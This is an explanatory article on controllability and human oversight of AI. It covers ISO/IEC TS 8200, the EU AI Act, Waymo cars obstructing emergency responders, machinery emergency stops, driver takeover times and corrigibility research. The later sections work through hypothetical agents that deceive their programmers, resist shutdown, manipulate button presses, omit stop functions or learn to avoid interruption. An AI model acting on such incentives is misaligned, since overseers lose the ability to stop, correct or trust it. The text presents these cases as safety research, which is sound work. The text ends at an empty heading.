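# Controllability and human oversight of AI systems in international standards

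## Control, oversight and the kinds of standard

In AI standards, controllability is the property of an AI system that lets an outside party intervene in its functioning. The related term human oversight means monitoring and control by people who can understand a system, intervene in it and stop it. Corrigibility, a related term from AI safety research, means a system's disposition not to resist when its developers or operators correct it or shut it down. In 2024 the two global standards organisations, ISO and IEC, published a specification on controllability. That year the European Union also made human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, in Article 14 of its AI Act. Standards committees have also been drafting texts on human oversight.

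### Three questions about stopping a machine

On 28 May 2026 a gas explosion destroyed much of an apartment complex in the Oak Cliff district of Dallas and killed three people. As fire crews headed there, a deputy constable, Jonathan Banda, found a driverless Waymo taxi stopped in the road. Audacy reported that body camera footage shows Banda urging the car to move, contacting support, and driving it aside himself after it was unlocked remotely. According to KERA (2026), the interaction lasted about three and a half minutes. Waymo told KERA that the car was partway through a three-point turn and that other vehicles passed freely while the officer dealt with it.

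Banda had neither built the car nor put it on the road, and he needed it gone. Whether someone in that position succeeds depends on three things:

- Is there a means to intervene?
- Can a person use it well and in time?
- Will the system comply?

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) describes how to stop the car and take it over. Stopping it is easy, since it will not drive itself while any door is open. Taking it over is harder because, in autonomous mode, the gear selector and parking brake do not respond to a person in the driver's seat, and the start-stop button does not switch the car off. An officer has to call Waymo's staff, through a hotline or a button on the steering wheel, and ask them to authorise manual mode. The staff may ask for proof of identity first. This presumably keeps strangers from driving off in the taxis, but it also makes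 the officer depend on a phone call. Being able to stop the car was no help in Dallas, where the problem was a car that had already stopped.

Controllability concerns the means of intervention. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) defines the "controller" as an authorised human or another external agent that intervenes. By that definition, Banda became a controller of the car only once he was authorised, and a second computer could have filled the same role. A system can therefore be controllable in the ISO/IEC sense with no person watching it.

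Human oversight involves a person. In Austin on 1 March 2026, another Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and the ambulance driver had to look for a different route. A police officer took over the car within a minute and a half of arriving and drove it into a parking garage, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The city's emergency medical service said it trains its crews for driverless cars that stop responding, whereas Dallas officials were still working out their protocols that month. Two incidents are not enough to show whether the training explains the quicker result in Austin, and the two times do not measure quite the same thing.

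In a third case, a person misused a working control. In January 2026 a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin because one of the company's remote assistants, employees who help the cars through unclear situations, wrongly told it that it could. The Tribune based this account on a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. The car received the instruction and followed it, so the error was entirely human. ISO/IEC call controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight", and "prerequisite" is apt because an overseer needs a control in order to act but may still use it wrongly.

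Self-driving cars do not always comply with human directions. Austin has logged 230 problems with them since 2023, including failures to follow police officers' directions. On a Bay Area freeway, officers slowing traffic to clear debris had to block a Waymo car with their patrol vehicles before it stayed back, as Police1 reported in *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. In a letter of 8 July 2026, its head, Jonathan Morrison, called the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes "a functional insufficiency" and gave developers until the end of the month to explain how they would fix it, as Axios reported in *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

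Morrison diagnoses a defect of perception and response. The cars missed flares, cones and flashing lights, and nobody has suggested that they had a goal that conflicted with stopping. Since 2015, researchers have worked under the name of corrigibility on a different kind of failure, in which a system registers the instruction to stop but has a goal that stopping would defeat. A competent person with a working off switch might still be unable to stop such a system.

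### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Writers often describe human oversight by the person's position relative to the "loop" in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI name three such arrangements.

A human in the loop can intervene in every decision the system takes. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI ethics, gives the example of a pilot who uses an AI system to identify a target and then authorises each stage of the engagement.

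A human on the loop supervises the system and can step in, but does not steer it from moment to moment. For example, a control room operator who monitors driverless metro trains and can stop any of them is on the loop.

A human in command decides whether, when and where to use the system. In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when children board and leave school buses. Waymo refused, according to the assistant chief of the district's police. The district could ticket individual cars, and did so 25 times between August and the following March, but Waymo decided whether to run or withdraw the fleet.

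Writers use these terms inconsistently, so a reader has to check the definition in each standard or contract. *Principles into Practice* adds "over the loop" for someone with strategic oversight who may have less information or less ability to intervene. Some authors use "in command" for a person who takes part in every decision, which is nearly the opposite of the Commission's meaning. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the history of these phrases and examines the ethical assumptions behind them.

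Phrases such as "in the loop" describe only a person's position and indicate little about the quality of that person's judgement. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons. The delegates argued that an operator who "is only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes a machine recommends is in the loop by any definition, yet exercises little or no judgement. They added that automation can itself carry out human judgement. The US Department of Defense had accordingly avoided the word "control" in its 2012 policy and asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

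Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish between direct and indirect control. Direct control is the degree to which a system depends on a human, for example whether an operator can override its decision. Indirect control is the trust people can place in a system's performance, which designers build beforehand through verification and testing. Most of what ISO and IEC mean by controllability is direct control.

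### Who writes the texts, and what kinds there are

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through technical committees whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on information technology has a subcommittee for AI, SC 42, which prepared TS 8200. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, two private associations that EU law recognises as standards organisations, run a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21.

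These bodies issue several kinds of document, which carry different weight. ISO describes a Technical Report as informative. It may contain survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art, but it sets no requirements. One example is ISO/IEC TR 24028, SC 42's report on trustworthiness in AI. A Technical Specification covers work that is still under technical development, or on which members cannot yet agree a full standard. ISO publishes it for immediate use and to collect feedback, and may later turn it into an International Standard. An International Standard, such as ISO/IEC 22989, gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for an activity or its results. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms, and the definition of controllability in TS 8200 comes from it.

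The letters in a document's name show its type, so "ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024" is the 2024 edition of Technical Specification 8200. Its publication as a Technical Specification means that in 2024 the committee's work on controllability was either unfinished or lacked the agreement needed for a full standard.

In EU law, a harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI adopts at the European Commission's request to apply a particular piece of EU legislation. As *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique* (Ho-Dac and Martinez, 2024) explains, the law states essential requirements in general terms, the standard turns them into technical ones, and the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that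 the authorities must treat its product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may prove compliance in another way, but it must then make the whole case itself.

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its request for standards to support the AI Act in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and human oversight was the fifth item on the list. A company that follows TS 8200 gets no presumption of conformity with the Act, because the Commission did not request that document and has not cited it.

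### From proposal to publication

Drafts circulate for years before a standard appears, and people cite them by stage. The ISO/IEC Directives, which govern the two organizations' technical work, list the abbreviations for these stages, and the European committees use a few of their own.

| Stage | Abbreviation | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| New work item proposal | NP | National bodies vote on whether to start the project. An accepted one is an approved work item (AWI). |
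| Working draft | WD | Experts in a working group write the text. |
| Committee draft | CD | The committee's national members comment on it. |
| Draft International Standard | DIS | All national bodies comment and vote. IEC calls its equivalent a CDV. |
| Final draft | FDIS | National bodies take a last yes-or-no vote. |
| Draft European standard | prEN | CEN or CENELEC circulates a complete draft. |
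| Public enquiry | (none) | National standards bodies invite comments on the prEN from anyone and then vote. |

A prEN becomes an EN, a European standard, after a successful enquiry and usually a further formal vote. The text may change considerably between stages, so a requirement in a committee draft or a prEN is evidence only of what the drafters intended at that date. A Technical Specification takes a shorter path, without the DIS vote, but TS 8200 still took two years and eight months. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an entry on the AI Standards Hub, a British site that tracks such documents, dates the start of the project to August 2021, the draft stage to October 2023 and publication to April 2024.

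### Voluntary, and mostly for sale

Standards published by bodies such as ISO or CEN are voluntary unless a law requires them or a customer writes them into a contract. Harmonised standards also remain formally voluntary, though the presumption of conformity gives companies a strong reason to use them. Ho-Dac and Martinez distinguish standards from law in three ways. Private bodies adopt standards by consensus among the interested parties, whereas a legislature adopts law by a democratic procedure. Compliance with standards is voluntary, while law binds everyone. Standards bodies also hold copyright and charge for copies, but anyone can read the law free of charge.

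Ho-Dac and Martinez also ask how much of the regulation of human oversight a legislature may leave to standards. Under EU case law, only the legislature may set the "essential rules" of a subject, meaning those that call for political choices, and legal scholars count rules on fundamental rights among them. The paper applies this to standards by analogy. Deciding when a person must be able to overrule a machine that affects someone's rights looks like such a choice. But lawmakers generally avoid tying a statute to one technique, because techniques change, so someone else has to supply the detail. Earlier EU rules required human control without defining its scope or tools, so companies and eventually judges had to work those out. The AI Act gives more detail and leaves the technical part to standards. Texas has taken another approach with driverless cars. Under rules due to take effect at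 the end of May 2026, each operator must write its own plan for how emergency responders should interact with its vehicles and give it to the state.

The price makes it harder to check what a standard requires. ISO/IEC TS 8200, which is 34 pages long, costs 159 Swiss francs. The free preview includes the contents list, the definitions and the beginning of the overview, but not the later clauses on transfer of control, requirements and testing. Most people who would have to rely on such a text in an emergency, for example a deputy constable, will never have seen it.

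This has begun to change for harmonised standards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case two transparency organisations brought against the Commission, that the public must have access to the full text of harmonised standards on toy safety. Ho-Dac and Martinez note that the Court had never before required this. The judges reasoned that such standards form part of EU law, and the same reasoning would apply to a future harmonised standard on human oversight. It would not require public access to an ISO/IEC specification that no EU law relies on.

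## Before AI standards: stopping machines and taking over from them

Engineers studied how to steer and stop machines, and how to take over from them, for decades before any committee wrote about controlling AI. The word "controllability" comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, where it has a narrower meaning than ISO and IEC later gave it.

### Kalman's controllability

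The engineer Kalman defined controllability in his 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. He defined it for what he called a plant, meaning a physical object that someone wants to control, such as a car, an aircraft or a chemical reactor. The state of a plant is the smallest set of numbers needed to predict its future behaviour, given its future inputs. A state is controllable if some input signal can bring the plant from that state to a chosen rest state in a finite time. A plant is completely controllable if every state it could be in is controllable.

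A cart on a frictionless track makes a simple example. Its state consists of two numbers, position and speed. At each time step the position changes by the speed, and the speed stays the same unless an input u changes it. In matrix form:

```
next state = A × state + B × u

A = | 1  1 |      state = | position |
    | 0  1 |              | speed    |
```

The column B shows where the input acts. To test the cart, an engineer writes B and the product AB side by side as a matrix and counts the independent columns, which gives the matrix's rank. For a state of n numbers and one input, the matrix has n columns, B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, and the plant is completely controllable if the rank is n. Lecture notes from Purdue University give the matrix in this form. Kalman used the inverse of A, which gives the same answer whenever A has an inverse.

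If a motor changes the cart's speed, B is (0, 1), AB is (1, 1), and the rank is 2, so the cart is completely controllable. For example, if the cart is 3 metres past its target and moving away at 1 metre per step, inputs of −5 and then +4 bring it to rest on the target in two steps. If the input instead shifts only the cart's position, as if someone picked it up and put it down elsewhere on the track, still rolling, B and AB are both (1, 0) and the rank is 1. An operator can then keep moving the cart back to the target but can never bring it to rest.

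Passing the test does not guarantee control in practice, because real inputs have limited strength. Kalman noted that if a plant is unstable, a limited input can bring it back only from a bounded set of states. For example, if a quantity doubles at every step and each correction is at most 1, a single correction brings it from 0.5 to zero. From 3, it grows to 5 and then 9 even with the largest correction, so no permitted input can bring it back. Control can also fail because of timing. In one of Kalman's examples, a plant oscillates at two frequencies and the controller can change its input only at fixed intervals. If the interval covers a whole number of cycles of both oscillations, the effects of the input cancel out and the controller cannot influence the states it finds at each interval.

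Kalman also defined a companion property, observability, which is whether an engineer can work out a system's full state from measurements. An engineer can calculate the cart's speed from its position at two successive steps, but cannot work out its position from records of its speed alone.

Kalman's controllability is a property of a mathematical model and does not depend on who supplies the input. The ISO/IEC property depends on whether someone or something outside the system can intervene. The cart that an operator can only reposition fails Kalman's test but allows intervention. A Waymo taxi is nearly the opposite case, since its own computer can steer it almost anywhere, while a person in the driver's seat needs the company's permission to steer it.

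### Emergency stops, and when cutting the power is dangerous

Factory machines have long needed controls that let a person stop them immediately. The EU's machinery law, *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), requires stop controls to take priority over start controls and most machines to have at least one emergency stop device. The emergency stop requirement does not apply to hand-held machines or to machines on which such a device would not reduce the risk. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) repeals the Directive.

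The international standard for the emergency stop is ISO 13850, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). A single human action must trigger the stop, which overrides every other function in every operating mode but must not impair protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The stop holds until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. The designer must also ensure that a person can decide to press the button without having to consider the consequences. This requires working out at the design stage what a sudden stop would do at any point in the machine's operation.

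An emergency stop also has to be available when someone needs it. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2015) rejects a device fitted to some small machines, such as bench drills, that has a red button on a hinged flap over the ordinary stop switch. If the flap is propped open, hitting the button does nothing.

ISO 13850 uses the phrase "span of control" for the section of machinery that a particular emergency stop device controls. ISO and IEC later used the same phrase for the parts of an AI system's interface that a controller can act on.

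A separate standard, IEC 60204-1 on the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into categories by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them:

- Category 0 cuts power to the actuators, the parts that produce motion, immediately. The machine then stops without control.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
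- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, according to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL that cites the standard.

A category 0 stop can drop a heavy load on someone, even though it looks like the safest choice. In a robot that lifts engines, the motor holds the arm up, and once the power is off only a brake keeps it there. Wear or oil can weaken that brake until the arm falls, according to DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), an information sheet from Germany's statutory accident insurers. DGUV recommends a second, redundant safeguard where people have to work under the arm. Where only their hands and arms are at risk, and only briefly, the machine should test its own brake at least once per shift or every eight hours. A successful test shows only that the brake can hold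 a load at rest, which is easier than stopping a moving one. DGUV therefore prefers a category 1 stop, in which the motor brings the arm to rest before the brake takes over.

The same concern appears in the general rules. Under the Directive, a power failure must not cause any moving part to fall, and a machine with wireless controls must stop automatically if it loses the signal. ISO notes that some equipment may have to keep running after an emergency stop, for example a magnetic chuck, which grips a workpiece with a magnet.

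### Bainbridge's ironies

Some systems have no safe way to stop quickly. An aircraft in flight has to stay under control until it lands, so a pilot or a computer must take over from whatever has failed. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) asked what taking over demands of a person. Her examples came mainly from process plants such as chemical works, with some from flight decks.

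Her starting point was that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After long periods of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The takeover comes when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. It also requires knowing the current state of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system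 has no such time and must act on very little information.

Monitoring fails for a different reason. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The problem is more serious if a computer decides faster than a person and uses more information, because the person cannot check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The same problem appears in later experiments on people who review the decisions of AI systems.

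Her advice on failures depended on how quickly they develop and what stopping costs. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator has time to diagnose the problem and shut it down by hand. Failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, operators can gain time with responses they have practised on a simulator until they no longer need to think about them.

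She also suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they give their operators the least practice.

Bainbridge reported no experiments of her own, and not all the studies she reviewed counted against automation. In one set of experiments, people controlled a single variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Her argument applies most strongly to long, quiet periods followed by a sudden handover. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist. *The ironies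 of human factors* (2025) extends the idea to training and procedures, which are often meant to suppress variation in how people work even though they depend on people's ability to adapt.

### How long drivers take to take over

Cars that drive themselves for part of a journey gave researchers a way to time the handover. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the simulated car drives itself, then gets a signal to take over.

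Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 people took to resume control of a simulated automated car at 70 miles per hour after being asked to take over. There was no emergency, and the drivers could respond when they felt ready. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they were watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton argued that designers should allow for this spread and stop relying on the average driver.

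Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. This figure is much shorter partly because many of the studies put an obstacle ahead, and drivers react faster when they have less time. Takeovers were slower when drivers were looking away from the road, especially if they held a device such as a phone, and when the request was only visual, with no sound or vibration. People who had already done a takeover in the same experiment responded faster, as Bainbridge's emphasis on practice would suggest.

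Real drivers probably take longer than these times suggest. Volunteers in a simulator expect something to happen, and few have spent months in a car that never required them to take over. A quick takeover can also be a poor one, because a driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without having understood the traffic, much like the plant operator who has to act before getting a feel for the process.

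### A legal rule for a failed handover

Governments have given people different roles when automation reaches its limit. Firlej and Taeihagh note that the US Department of Transportation, in its 2018 policy document AV 3.0, no longer assumed that an automated vehicle needs a human in control. Under the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended should either seek further human input or end the engagement.

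UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, sets out a timed procedure for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway without the driver's hands on the wheel. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The system must recognise when it is about to reach its limits and issue a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. It keeps driving while it waits. If the driver does not respond, the warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and slows the car to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can take over at any point before the car stops. If the car or the system has a severe failure, the manoeuvre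 can begin at once.

When the system can foresee a limit, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 60 km/h the car travels about 167 metres in the 10 seconds and about another 35 while braking. At 130 km/h the total is more than 500 metres.

The regulation also requires the machine to monitor the person, the reverse of the arrangement Bainbridge described. The system checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has detected fewer than two such signs in the previous 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning has no effect, it issues a transition demand.

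Ten seconds is well above both medians that Eriksson and Stanton measured, but their slowest driver needed longer. The manoeuvre exists for such cases. The original regulation had the car stop in its lane, where it can still cause a collision on a motorway. The 2022 amendment that raised the speed limit also let systems change lanes, so a car can try to reach the hard shoulder before it stops. ISO/IEC TS 8200 later treated the transfer of control, including failed transfers, as a general problem for AI systems.

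## From 2015: will an AI system accept being switched off?

Designers of emergency stops and takeover requests assume that the machine will carry out the command. When these controls fail, the usual cause is a worn brake, a lost signal or an inattentive driver. Corrigibility researchers drop that assumption. They study systems that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal, and ask when such a system would have reason to disable its off switch or mislead its operators. A system with such a reason would still count as controllable in the ISO/IEC sense until it acted on that reason.

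### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to resist

The founding paper is *Corrigibility* (2015) by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It considers an agent that maximises a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is. For almost any such function, the agent can expect a higher score if it keeps running, so it has reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which cannot do so if it is switched off.

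The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. If programmers find that they gave the agent the wrong function and want to replace it, the agent has reason to prevent this, because the replacement leads to worse outcomes by its current function. This holds even if the agent has learned that its programmers intended something else, and it may then have reason to hide the mismatch from them.

Programmers can stop and rewrite simple software whenever they like, but Soares and colleagues were concerned with agents capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, talking the programmers out of using it, or building a new agent without an off switch. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate them, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must keep itself and any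 agents it builds open to correction.

Soares and colleagues rejected the idea of penalising an agent for deceiving its programmers or blocking its shutdown button. The agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would search for ways to do so that the penalty did not cover. They compared this to repairing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They wanted a design in which the incentive to resist never arises.

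### Setting the reward for shutdown

To make the problem precise, Soares and colleagues reduced it to three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have an ordinary utility function U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a function U_S that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into one function that meets five conditions:

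1. The agent has reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has reason to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects it pursues U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. The size of that reward can determine whether the agent deceives its programmers. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can deceive them, which lowers that probability to 0.1 but also lowers the value of normal operation to 9. If the reward for shutdown is 0, honesty is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and deception is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent deceives. Once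 the reward reaches 7.75, the agent no longer gains by deceiving.

A high reward causes the opposite problem. If the agent can give up 1 unit to raise the probability of a press to 0.9, it gains by doing so once the reward exceeds 10.25. An agent that could not reach the button might do harm on purpose to make its programmers press it. In this example, rewards between 7.75 and 10.25 are safe, but the range narrows as the agent has to give up less to manipulate the outcome. If it gives up only 0.1, the safe range is 9.775 to 10.025. The right reward also moves whenever the agent's prospects change, for example when it wins a lottery and so has more to lose from shutdown.

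### Utility indifference

Armstrong, one of the four authors, had proposed a technique that adjusts the reward automatically, called utility indifference. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent's function is:

```
if nobody presses:    U = U_N
if somebody presses:  U = U_S + f

f = E[U_N | nobody presses] − E[U_S | somebody presses]
```

E[ ] stands for the expected value, and the agent recalculates f for each first action it considers. f gives the agent whatever it would have expected to gain if nobody had pressed the button, and subtracts whatever it expects to gain from being shut down. In the example above, the honest action is worth 10 whether or not anyone presses, and deception is worth 9 either way. The agent therefore will not give up any value to change the probability of a press. If someone presses, it shuts down, because f does not depend on what it does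 afterwards.

Soares and colleagues then showed that this agent fails three of their five conditions. One failure is that the agent has no reason to make sure that shutdown works in the machines it builds, even though it does not resist its own shutdown. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction equipment, and adding a stop function would take a tiny amount of time. Equipment that keeps running after a shutdown command scores very badly under U_S, but f compensates the agent for exactly that loss, so the agent leaves out the stop function to save time.

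The agent also has reason both to cause and to prevent button presses, because it plans as if the button will never be pressed. For example, an agent might get 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula values building the arm at 10. The agent builds it, although the arm does not affect the coin. If an arm already pressed the button whenever the coin landed heads, the agent would remove it. In a more serious setting, the same agent could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

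Soares and colleagues thought a different treatment of hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about fixing the construction equipment problem, because the technique depends entirely on compensating the agent for shutdown. Armstrong's version avoids that failure, but its agents act as if they held false beliefs and so accept bad bets.

Later work clarified when indifference is enough. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that an agent may still have reason to avoid a state where someone can press the button if it receives the compensation only on reaching that state. *Human Control* (2023) gives assumptions under which the technique works. People must stay vigilant and be able to shut down the agent and anything it has built, the agent must treat every instruction as possible, and caution must have no downside. The assumption that people can shut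 down anything the agent has built did not hold in the construction equipment case.

Defining shutdown is also hard. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped controlling its machines at once, much as a robot can drop its load when the power is cut. If the agent first had to dismantle what it had built, parts of the agent would have to keep running for hours or days.

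### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives the machine the goal of maximising a person's utility and leaves it uncertain about what that utility is. Pressing the off switch then gives the machine information about that utility, because a person who stops it probably has a reason.

In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but it knows only a probability distribution over U. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

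A human who always judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. A robot that does not wait gets the better of acting and switching off, based on the average of U alone. The difference is the value of deferring to the human:

```
value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)
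```

The gain from deferring to the human is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability both to U being above 0 and to it being below 0. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring is worth 6 because the human blocks the bad case, so the gain is 4.

Real people make mistakes. If the human judges correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 6q − 4(1 − q), or 10q − 4. This exceeds 2, the value of acting without waiting, only when q is above 0.6. That threshold is also the robot's chance of being right if it acts. In general, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot leans towards acting, it does better to defer only if the human's judgement is more reliable than its own. A robot that is 95% sure of its action would have reason to defer only if it expected the human to be right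 more than 95% of the time. The incentive to defer can therefore shrink as machines improve.

The threshold changes when the stakes are unequal. If the bad outcome is worth −100, acting at once is worth −34, so the robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, which is worth 0. Waiting is worth 46q − 40, so the robot waits only if the overseer's reliability, q, exceeds about 0.87. Otherwise it switches itself off.

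Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the extreme case. A robot with no uncertainty about U defers only to a perfectly rational human. They did not think deference was always desirable, and gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derived this formula:

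```
value of deferring = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(correction)
```

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as U rises. The last term is the expected loss if the human overruled the robot's best guess at random. Greater uncertainty favours deferring to the human, but only if the human's decisions reflect what is good for them.

In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so a designer cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

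Soares and colleagues had already rejected uncertainty about goals as a general remedy. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what produces that. The agent might find out which drugs work best, and would then resist attempts to turn it off and stop it drugging people. The Off-Switch Game avoids this by assuming that the robot's goal is the human's utility and that the robot treats a press of the off switch as evidence about that utility. If the designers get this link wrong, the guarantee fails. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds that an agent which learns its goals from people has reason to manipulate them into approving changes that remove its restrictions.

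The game also has only one round, and the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives each side private information and shows that giving either side more can make the robot defer to the human more often or less often. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot that is certain about an imperfect human's preferences will disable its switch.

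### When interruptions distort learning

Many AI systems are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Such an agent might learn to avoid interruption without any plan to resist it, because interruptions reduce its reward.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The interventions teach the robot to stay indoors, although its operators only meant to keep it dry and still wanted the boxes brought in.

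Orseau and Armstrong's solution treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour, and requires that what the agent learns should approach the best behaviour for a world without further interruptions. Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Two classic methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table Q of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. After each step, both adjust the entry for the action just taken towards a target:

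```
Q-learning:  reward + γ × (highest Q in the next situation)
Sarsa:       reward + γ × (Q of the action actually taken next)
```

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the best next action even when an operator forces a different one, so the interruption does not enter its estimates. Sarsa uses the forced action, so interruptions lower its estimate of everything that leads to them.

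A two-room example with γ = 0.5 shows the effect. In the first room, action A gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second room, while action B gives 0.9 and keeps the agent there. In the second room, A gives 1 again, but an operator may force the agent to take B, which gives 0. Without interruptions, always choosing A is worth 2 and always choosing B is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, always choosing A is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay out of the room where people can interrupt it, while Q-learning still learns to choose A. Orseau and Armstrong corrected Sarsa by having it update its table with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

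They also proved that an idealised agent, able to learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made interruptible in this sense. But the proofs describe long-run behaviour, and they require the agent to ignore some early interruptions so that it can explore enough to learn. An emergency stop that works only some of the time would not meet ISO 13850. The proofs also assume that the designers chose the right rewards.

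Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without a table of values and include several widely used training algorithms. They also noted that an agent that learns to disregard interruptions will not prepare for them. If operators switch it off at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong suspected that handling such scheduled interruptions would need a completely different solution.

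### Thornley's theorem

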